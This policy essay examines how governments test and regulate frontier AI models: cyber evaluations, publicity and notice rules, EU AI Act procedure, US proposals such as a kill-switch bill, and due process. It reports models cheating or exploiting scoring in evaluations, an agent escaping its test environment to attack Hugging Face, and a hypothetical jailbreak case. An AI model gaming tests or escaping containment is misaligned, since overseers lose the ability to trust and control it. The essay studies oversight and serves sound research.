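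The British institute had separately tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and this agrees with CAISI's result. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Defenders can use the best closed models during that time to find and patch flaws before similar tools become available without safeguards.

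Even a careful evaluation can credit a model with a skill it did not use. CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests and found models that had obtained the solution or exploited the scoring system. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the private testing company Irregular had a similar problem with GLM-5.3. Testers therefore need to publish both their scores and how they checked for cheating.

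### The British evaluation of Mythos Preview

Unlike CAISI's reports, the UK AI Security Institute's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview covered a closed model, to which the developer had given the institute early access. The institute compared it with earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview was the first to complete the simulation "The Last Ones", but it could not complete a second, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. The institute warned against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

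The evaluation covered only cyber capabilities, so a health ministry could not use it to learn whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon. It also did not measure Anthropic's safeguards. That omission made sense while Anthropic was withholding the model from the public, but the results would not have been enough to decide whether a general release was safe.

Others soon used the published data. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the institute's analysis supported Anthropic's claims about the model. He also passed on an argument by Drew Breunig, who noticed that the model did better the more computing the testers paid for. Breunig concluded that defenders may have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them (Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

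The findings aged quickly, and anyone who relied on the April report in June would have underestimated Mythos Preview. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

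### Whether the testers are neutral

CAISI can test an open model without asking anyone, but needs developers' help to examine a closed one thoroughly. For the GLM-5.2 report, it ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The public cannot get those versions, so Anthropic and OpenAI presumably cooperated. Developers that cooperate can negotiate confidentiality, but a developer that posts its weights lacks that bargaining power.

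This helps explain why CAISI has published more about Chinese models than American ones. Its predecessor published joint tests of American models with its British counterpart in late 2024. Since that predecessor became CAISI in June 2025, every evaluation of a particular developer's models in NIST's list of CAISI publications has been about a Chinese company. Those reports include American models mainly for comparison. CAISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards, but the public learned its opinion of them only from Anthropic.

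CAISI has good reasons to treat Chinese and American models differently. The president told it to study Chinese models, and publishing a security flaw in a widely used American product could help attackers before the developer fixes it. But because readers see detailed accounts of Chinese models' weaknesses and hardly any of American models' weaknesses, they may wrongly conclude that American models have few.

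CAISI's official role adds to the suspicion. NIST tasks it with assessing "U.S. and adversary" systems and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. A body with that mission can still measure accurately, and its reports on V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking suggest that its staff did not suppress inconvenient results. CAISI's findings would be easier to trust if the commerce secretary did not promote American products in the same press release.

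Some of CAISI's wording is also open to question, but because it published its table of results, readers can check the summary and disagree with it. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics, although the largest gains in the table are in those areas. The score on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, rose from 36.7% to 50.5%, while the Cybench score did not change.

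The GLM-5.2 safeguard tests raise a different fairness problem. CAISI tested American models with their developers' filters in place and GLM-5.2 without added filters. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between using a hosted American service and running a Chinese model on its own servers. For someone using Z.ai's hosted service, it could exaggerate the difference, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results.

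The British institute has a different conflict of interest, because it depends on developers for early access to their closed models and so has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its finding that Mythos Preview was exceptionally capable also suited Anthropic. But the institute reported the failure on Cooling Tower too, and it had built the test series long before Mythos Preview existed. Deciding whether to publish a report that a cooperating developer wanted to keep private would be a harder test of its independence.

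### Publicity as a sanction

A company can lose customers and investors over a government report before it has had a chance to respond. Ernest Gellhorn, an American law professor, accepted in *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (*Harvard Law Review*, 1973) that agencies need to warn the public about dangers. But he argued that bad publicity from an agency can do as much damage as a formal penalty, without the hearing and proof that a penalty would require.

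One of his examples was the cranberry scare of 1959. Shortly before Thanksgiving, when Americans eat most of their cranberries, the secretary of health, education and welfare announced that some of the crop contained traces of a weedkiller linked to cancer in rats. Sales collapsed across the country, including for growers whose fruit was clean. The government later compensated growers, but it could not undo the loss of that season's sales.

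Courts rarely help in such cases, because a press release, like an informal request, is usually not a final agency action they can review. Even a company that won a lawsuit would win after its customers had left. Federal law lets people ask an agency to correct inaccurate information it has published, but only after the damage has begun.

In 1973, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted a recommendation based on Gellhorn's work. It advised agencies to set written standards for publicity, keep it factual and accurate, and avoid disparaging language that its purpose does not require. Under the recommendation, agencies should also give a company in a proceeding advance notice and time to prepare a response, where feasible, and publish any correction as prominently as the original statement.

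Agencies were free to ignore this advice, and many did. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies in the Internet Era* (2011), Nathan Cortez, another law professor, found that some agencies had adopted standards but most had not, and that neither Congress nor the courts had forced them to. Meanwhile, the internet had made it much easier for agencies to publicise accusations and much harder for companies to escape old ones.

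Most of CAISI's technical reports would meet the 1973 standards fairly well. They describe their methods, admit limits and, in the case of GLM-5.2, print the developer's claims beside CAISI's results. Lutnick's remarks about DeepSeek would do badly, because "dangerous and shortsighted" is a judgement about a whole class of products. Corrections are also a weak point, because NIST updated its DeepSeek page in November 2025 and its Kimi K3 page in August 2026 without listing what changed on either.

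How much a bad report hurts an AI developer probably depends on its customers. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. A year of critical findings had evidently not driven buyers away. Developers that sell to government agencies or depend on investors have more to lose. CAISI noted that Z.ai's market value had grown from $7 billion to $65 billion in about six months, so even a small fall in its share price after a mistaken report would cost shareholders a great deal.

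### Notice before publication

Congress has given companies stronger protection from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the American agency that polices goods such as toys, heaters and lawnmowers. Under section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, the commission generally has to notify a manufacturer at least 15 days before publishing information that would let the public identify the company. It must also give the manufacturer a summary of the information and a reasonable opportunity to comment. The commission has to take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that publishing it is fair in the circumstances.

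The manufacturer can ask the Commission to publish the manufacturer's comments with the information. If the manufacturer says a document is inaccurate and the Commission decides to publish it anyway, the Commission must normally notify the manufacturer and then wait at least five more days. During that time, the manufacturer can ask a federal court to block publication. If the Commission later finds that it published something inaccurate or misleading about a product's safety, it must take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in a way equivalent to the original publication.

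The law has exceptions for emergencies. The Commission can shorten the notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require less notice, and it does not have to follow the ordinary procedure for products it has reasonable cause to believe are imminently hazardous. Consumer groups still complain that section 6(b) lets companies delay warnings and bargain over their wording. In 2021 members of Congress introduced the Sunshine in Product Safety Act to repeal the section.

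Section 6(b) does not apply to CAISI, but the Kimi K3 case shows how a similar rule could delay a warning. Moonshot planned to post the weights by 27 July 2026, and the joint assessment came out four days before that. If CAISI had finished its tests and sent Moonshot a summary on 22 July, such a rule would have barred it from publishing until 6 August. If Moonshot had called the findings inaccurate and CAISI had disagreed, the earliest date would have been 11 August, even without a lawsuit, and defenders would have received the warning about two weeks after anyone could download the model.

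An emergency exception could avoid most of this delay. CAISI might give Moonshot 48 hours to respond and state publicly that the planned release of the weights justified the shorter period. That would be enough time for Moonshot to notice if testers had used the wrong settings or an outdated version, though probably not to repeat the tests. CAISI could publish on time with a short reply from the company, then add a fuller one later.

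Allowing the full 15 days for the DeepSeek report would have done very little harm, because R1 had been available since January 2025 and no release depended on the results. DeepSeek could have objected to the use of a single American model in the cost comparison, and readers could have judged the objection for themselves.

Advance notice also lets the developer of a closed model repair its safeguards before attackers read about a flaw in them. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a vulnerability before they describe it publicly. A developer also needs time to test whether the finding matters. Anthropic published its comparison of Fable 5 with other models, its main answer to Amazon's report, 18 days after the June order. With open weights, notice can still prevent errors, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

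*Red Lines* proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). That would leave almost no time for comment and little for testing. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and a week was enough only for a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3. A 72-hour report could warn that a model seems dangerous, but it should not rank companies or recommend that buyers avoid them.

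A notice rule for AI would have to protect foreign developers, since CAISI has mostly written about them. Some officials would dislike giving a Chinese company an early look at an American assessment, although a summary could leave out any working attack. The rule should also cover what officials say when they announce the results. Section 6 of the product safety law applies to statements by individual commissioners and staff as well as to formal reports. A similar rule limited to CAISI's tables would not have covered the most damaging claims about DeepSeek, which were in the commerce secretary's press release.

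## The case for binding review under a statute

A developer can ignore a published finding and decline a voluntary review. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order took two models offline, but its legal authority was doubtful and it followed no published standard. Supporters of binding review want a law that gives one agency clear power to restrict a dangerous model and sets the standards and procedure for using it.

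In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the national security analyst Martijn Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has no trusted process for checking a security concern about a model and no proportionate remedies when the concern proves real. Officials therefore fall back on emergency export controls and private pressure. Even if the government's technical case about Fable 5 was sound, he thinks officials needed a better way to test it than believing Amazon over Anthropic. He would put OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta through the same process.

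Before Commerce acted against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for government to have the power to block models. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. He wants developers to put frontier models through testing and auditing, as makers of cars, aircraft and drugs must do. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published two days before the June order, he thinks government should block or reverse the release of a model that falls short. Anthropic later complained about how officials had used their power, but it already accepted that they should have one.

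OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that elected governments should make the rules and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. OpenAI would require government evaluation of the most capable models but let developers decide whether to release them.

A statute can also appeal to people who distrust regulation, because it limits officials as well as companies. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) said the June order raised a question of arbitrary power and strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework for AI.

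### The European Union's procedure

The European Union already has a law of this kind. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and report incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, and its enforcement powers under the Act apply from 2 August 2026.

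Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. An alert does not restrict the model, but it gives the Commission grounds to investigate. The Commission set up the panel, which can have up to 60 members, through a separate regulation in 2025.

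Under Article 91, the Commission can then demand documents and other information from the provider. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fine for a misleading answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which gives both sides a chance to clear up misunderstandings.

If the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider has complied, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can require access to the model through its API or other technical means, including access to source code.

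Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its legal duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. This condition is vaguer even though the remedy is more severe, but the general EU principle of proportionality still limits its use.

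The provider can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This procedure would have suited the June dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic could have offered to build its new classifier, and a formal decision would have recorded the company's commitments and when the case closed.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product safety checks. An authority must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can issue an order immediately, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and then promptly review the order.

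Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a withdrawal, but the withdrawal stays in force during the case unless a court suspends it.

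The European procedure has two weaknesses as a response to a fast-moving danger. It does not require the Commission's approval before release, so the AI Office may start its inquiry only after millions of people have the model. It also sets no overall deadline for the inquiry, which could leave a provider under suspicion for months. By early December 2026 the enforcement powers had been in force for only four months, so the Act is more useful as a design than as evidence of how well such a system works.

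### The American proposals of 2026

The idea of a federal review office predates the disputes of 2026. In the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence* bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The newer proposals describe in more detail what such an office could do.

The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them.

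A government agency could act against a developer on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that penalties should depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

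One of several limits on the agency that Anthropic offers lawmakers would bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, but it could leave the agency unable to act if government testers found a grave danger that the evaluator had missed. Under that rule, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would not have been enough to justify a restriction.

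Amodei's later plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes further and proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the plan would let government block training runs as well as releases. Agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and an agency could stop work on any model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh describes this as close to a "license to train".

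OpenAI's blueprint is much less restrictive. After evaluating a model, CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would only have to publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI permanent legal status, money, computers for classified work and the freedom to hire quickly before adding this duty.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE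 BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the penalties would be up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. If CISA applied the kill-switch requirement to open models, it could in effect ban their release, because developers cannot shut down downloaded copies.

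| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | Strongest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's review agency | A frontier model raises national security questions | A new agency created by statute | Emergency remedies under new legal authority |
| Anthropic's June framework | Inadequate reports or evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency, possibly only through a court | Limits on a model already in use |
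| Amodei's November plan | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A qualified agency | Stopping a training run |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A highly capable model is approaching public release | CAISI evaluates, but the developer decides | Recommended changes and public disclosure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes serious harm | The secretary of homeland security | Shutdown |

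OpenAI wants a legal deadline for each evaluation, though it does not suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. A developer could release a model without appealing, but it might still want a way to correct a damaging evaluation before it is published.

Anthropic's framework would give developers a fast route to court. One version would require the agency to sue for every remedy unless catastrophe were imminent. In that case, the agency could restrict a model at once, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a court could normally review a shutdown order as final agency action, unless the bill provides otherwise, but the model would already be offline by the time the court ruled.

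Amodei's plan would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei also wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

None of these proposals is law. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since chosen as caucus chair, wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who favours light regulation, could still veto any bill.

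### The choice of agency and the stage of review

OpenAI and the White House disagree about who should run the tests. President Trump's June order gave the NSA the central role, but OpenAI prefers the civilian testers at CAISI (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said CAISI had the "sophisticated testing" needed and already worked closely with developers. OpenAI still wants the security agencies to lend CAISI staff and data.

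This division of labour suits a law that depends on published standards. A spy agency may know more about what foreign attackers can do, but it has strong reasons to keep its tests secret, and a developer cannot prepare for a standard it has never seen. CAISI would need firmer protection from political control than it has had in 2026. OpenAI's plan to have CAISI's director report directly to the commerce secretary would give the centre more influence inside government, but might also bring it closer to the officials who restrict and promote the industry's products.

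The proposals also differ on whether review should begin before release or during training. An incident in July supports Amodei's case for starting during training. An OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent ran partly on an unreleased model, and OpenAI was testing its hacking abilities in an internal evaluation. A review that began shortly before public release could have come too late to prevent the attack.

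However, an agency that can stop training has to act on weaker evidence, because testers can examine a finished model but have to predict what an unfinished one will be able to do after months of further work. The agency could also stop a project that would have turned out to be harmless, and nobody would learn of the mistake. Power over internal testing would deal with the Hugging Face incident more directly, because an agency could require secure test environments and suspend an unsafe experiment while letting the developer continue training.

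Rasser and the Kill Switch Act's sponsors want the government to have emergency powers to act when a company cannot or will not, but OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no such power over a release. If an evaluation found that a model could help people make a biological weapon, and the developer released it anyway, officials would again have to rely on export law or a private threat to stop it.

### Measuring the severity of a jailbreak

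Any law that lets an agency act against a model needs some measure of how serious a problem with the model is. If no developer can rule out jailbreaks, as Anthropic argues, a law that allowed a restriction whenever someone found a jailbreak would let officials restrict any model they chose.

Under the Kill Switch Act, one trigger for action by the department is unintended conduct that has caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk with a higher threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. But its definition covers harm that a model might cause in future. A trigger based on past harm cannot prevent the first disaster, though it is easier to prove.

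The bill also lets the department act after a loss of control, even if it causes no deaths or damage. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition could be read broadly enough to cover a single jailbroken answer. CISA would have to write rules that distinguish such cases from an agent that escapes its test environment.

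For jailbreaks, Anthropic has proposed four criteria and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone can find or obtain the method.

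Anthropic describes what would earn a low or high score on each criterion but does not give a numerical scale. Suppose an agency uses a scale of 0 to 3 for each criterion to score Heron, the imaginary model that an American company submitted for voluntary review. A researcher finds that Heron will write working attack code for one brand of water-pump controller if the request looks like part of a repair manual. No other available model can do this, so capability gain scores 3. The method works only on that controller, so breadth scores 0. It takes an expert about 40 attempts, so ease scores 1. Discoverability scores 0 because the researcher has told only the company and finding the method requires specialist knowledge. The total is 4 out of 12.

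Two weeks later, someone posts a prompt online that works on the first try. Ease and discoverability both rise to 3, bringing the total to 9. Heron has not changed, but the company that owns it now has much less time to fix the flaw. A law could give the company a few weeks to fix a flaw that scores 4, and require it to block all questions about industrial controllers immediately when the score reaches 9. In both cases, people could keep using Heron for other work.

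But a simple total can be misleading. Another jailbreak might unlock dozens of kinds of attack, work every time and be all over the internet, yet give users nothing that older models do not. It would score 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other measures, which also adds up to 9. Restricting that model would do little to stop attackers, who could use an older one. The law should therefore require a minimum capability gain before an agency counts the other scores.

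The four criteria also leave out how much damage an attack could do. A flaw that endangers a city's water supply could get the same score as one that lets vandals deface school websites. Anthropic takes damage into account when it describes its most severe class of jailbreak, giving attacks on power grids and banks as an example. A law would need to make potential damage a separate test.

Another difficulty is that capability gain depends on what other models are available. Once a downloadable model can attack the same pump controller, Heron's score falls to 0, although the pumps are no safer. That makes sense for deciding whether restricting Heron would help, but it also means one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone else. Anthropic has an interest in this criterion too, because its main defence of Fable 5 was that other models could produce the same results, so an agency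 would need to run that comparison itself.

A measure of jailbreaks would not cover every capability concern. Lutnick's letter of 12 June cited access by foreign military intelligence services, which could happen without a jailbreak. An agency would need a different test for that danger, based on who had access and what they could do with it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules or the agency that should restrain it. Large developers can afford evaluators, lawyers and security staff, so a law that requires companies to have these before selling a frontier model may protect established companies from new competitors.

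The companies' proposals give some reason for suspicion. OpenAI's deadline would let it release a model whenever CAISI did not finish its review in time. Anthropic's limits on agency discretion would make it harder for officials to repeat what they did to Fable 5. Both companies also want CAISI or its successor to draw on industry knowledge, and OpenAI suggests having experienced AI researchers work in government temporarily. An agency that depends on such people may hesitate to rule against their former or future employers.

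Anthropic's main answer is to exempt smaller companies. Under its proposal, a start-up that earns $20 million a year and spends $100 million on research would be exempt even if it trained a very large model. This largely meets the objection about start-ups, but a small company could still build a dangerous model. The exemption also does less for a company that is about to cross the threshold and must suddenly pay for the whole system.

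Amodei can also point out that his plan would burden Anthropic. The company is adopting the 14-day wait and delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But the voluntary wait is far shorter than the one he wants in law, and a rule that slowed every leading developer would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day he published the plan, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect it to ruin the business.

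Rasser argues that the government let unverified claims from a private company decide what happened to Fable 5, which he calls "the very definition of capture". An agency with its own testers could at least have checked Amazon's findings before acting on them. He wants the agency to have proper funding and specific safeguards against industry influence.

His reply is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but it does not prove that a permanent agency would stay independent. That would depend partly on how evaluators are paid, because a developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests a common industry fund, random assignment in high-stakes cases and a waiting period before evaluators can take certain jobs. A law requiring these safeguards would be harder to dismiss as favouring Anthropic.

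### Delay and outdated standards

Mandatory review could delay useful models, including tools that defenders need. OpenAI's deadline would limit the delay by allowing a model to be released if the government had not finished evaluating it in time. But a dangerous model could then go on sale because CAISI lacked staff or computers, and a developer might use up the time by answering questions slowly. Congress could pause the countdown while the developer owes CAISI information. It could also allow one short extension if CAISI explained in writing what it still had to test.

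Developers now update their models often, so reviewing every version would cause more delay than reviewing one major release. OpenAI proposes clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. A small improvement in writing style would not require one, but a large jump in the ability to exploit software might. The agency would need a quick screening test to tell such changes apart, because a developer may not know in advance how an update will affect a dangerous capability.

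A fixed standard can also go out of date. Anthropic and the EU have already set their computing thresholds at a tenth of the one in the 2023 reporting rule. Anthropic expects developers may need less computing power to train dangerous models in future, so it suggests moving towards thresholds based on capability. It also suggests that the agency review the criteria at least once a year. The European Commission can already update its threshold and designate individual models that fall below it.

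Measuring capability directly would tie the law more closely to the danger, but it gives the agency more discretion. Lehane raised this problem with the NSA's planned benchmark when he asked, "when do you hit the capability threshold?" The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support, is an extreme case. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would need permits for "advanced" AI work from a new department, whose head could repeatedly redefine "advanced." The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, a penalty that is hard to justify when one official can change which work requires a permit.

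A better statute would specify the dangers and the procedure, and let the agency set the test scores that trigger review. The agency could change those scores each year after public comment, applying the new ones only to models submitted after the change. It could publish the skills it tests and the scores that trigger review, but keep the exact questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them.

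State laws make it harder still to keep standards consistent. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomes the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. OpenAI wants a strong federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. His approach would protect people if the federal standard fell behind, but a developer might have to satisfy several tests before one release.

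### Political misuse of a lawful power

A clear statute would remove the legal doubts that left the June order open to challenge, but it would also help any future official who wanted to punish a developer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes that the federal government has repeatedly singled out one AI company for arbitrary rules and sanctions. Its main example is that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, although his case for an agency does not depend on it.

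Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and to ignore anything unrelated to the evidence about their risks. A developer that received harsher treatment could then show a court how the agency had handled a comparable model, but only if the agency keeps records that the court can see. Officials could also still choose to investigate a company they dislike before others, and even a fair investigation can delay a release and frighten customers.

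Requiring a court's approval for longer restrictions would help more. An official could still stop a dangerous model for a few days, but would soon have to defend the decision before an independent judge. Congress would also have to limit the use of older laws. Otherwise, the commerce secretary could still send another is-informed letter whenever the new agency refused to act, and developers would have to comply with the new system while getting little protection from it.

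## What process a developer is owed

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 before Anthropic had seen any written evidence against them. American law normally requires the government to give a party a hearing before taking something from it, with exceptions for emergencies. The dispute is about whether the danger was urgent enough to postpone a hearing and, if so, how soon afterward the government had to hold one.

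Due process consists of several protections, and a developer may get some of them without the others:

- Notice tells the developer what the government is about to do. Officials telephoned Anthropic on 12 June, and the binding letter followed the same day.
- Reasons explain the decision. Lutnick's letter named a risk but, as Anthropic complained in a statement that Rasser quotes, gave no specific details.
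- Access to the evidence lets the developer check those reasons. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence".
- A chance to answer lets the developer correct mistakes. Amodei argued with officials by telephone, and company staff met them three days later.
- An impartial decision comes from someone who did not bring the accusation. Lutnick imposed the restriction and also decided when to lift it.
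- An appeal lets someone else correct a wrong decision. Export rules generally let a company appeal to the under secretary of commerce, but that was Jeffrey Kessler, who works for Lutnick.

Officials can send notice, short reasons and a summary of the evidence within an hour or so. An impartial decision takes longer, so it is the protection an emergency is most likely to delay.

### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

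American courts decide how much process someone is owed, and when, with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his federal disability benefits after officials concluded that he was no longer disabled. They had told him their reasons and let him reply in writing, but he wanted a hearing in person before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing three factors:

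- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguards.

Eldridge's case depended mostly on doctors' written reports, so an in-person hearing would have added little. If he won later, he would also receive the payments he had missed.

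Before a court applies the test to a developer, it has to find that the government took away the developer's "liberty" or "property". Commerce would probably argue that nobody has a right to export technology that Congress has told officials to control. Anthropic could point to its contracts with American customers, who also lost access. Commerce might reply that its letter restricted only foreign persons and that Anthropic chose to shut out everyone else. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and the reply is weak if that left the company no other safe way to comply.

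Anthropic's private interest was large. It lost the use of its two newest models worldwide and, unlike Eldridge, had no obvious way to recover the lost income. But the restriction was temporary, and the company could still sell its older models.

The risk of a mistake also favours Anthropic. The government was relying on a finding by Amazon, and its importance depended on whether other models could produce the same results. Officials could have tested this technical question, and Anthropic later reported that other models could. An exchange of written evidence might have exposed any error within a day or two.

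The government's reason to act quickly was strongest on the first night. If the jailbreak really gave users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, each extra day of sales could have helped attackers. But officials could have told Anthropic more at little risk, because they had already telephoned the company about the problem and a confidential summary of the evidence would not have alerted anyone else.

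On these facts, the test probably let Commerce suspend access first, provided officials had credible evidence of a serious danger. It gives much less support to an 18-day restriction without a structured hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the immediate suspension but found a violation of due process because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so the trainer could have served his whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

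Unlike the racing trainer, Anthropic had almost daily talks with officials after 15 June, and the government could call those talks a hearing. However, no published account describes a deadline for a decision or anyone independent who heard both sides.

The Court has also accepted much longer delays. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it upheld a law that could leave a suspended bank officer waiting up to 90 days for a decision. A grand jury had already indicted the officer, so a body outside the banking agency had found grounds for the accusation. CAISI could provide a similar check on a capability concern by reproducing a reported jailbreak before Commerce acted on it.

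### When to suspend first

A simple model shows why the timing of a hearing matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the daily harm that a suspension would prevent if it is, and *C* the daily cost of the suspension to the developer and its customers. Suspending at once makes sense when

*p* × *H* > *C*.

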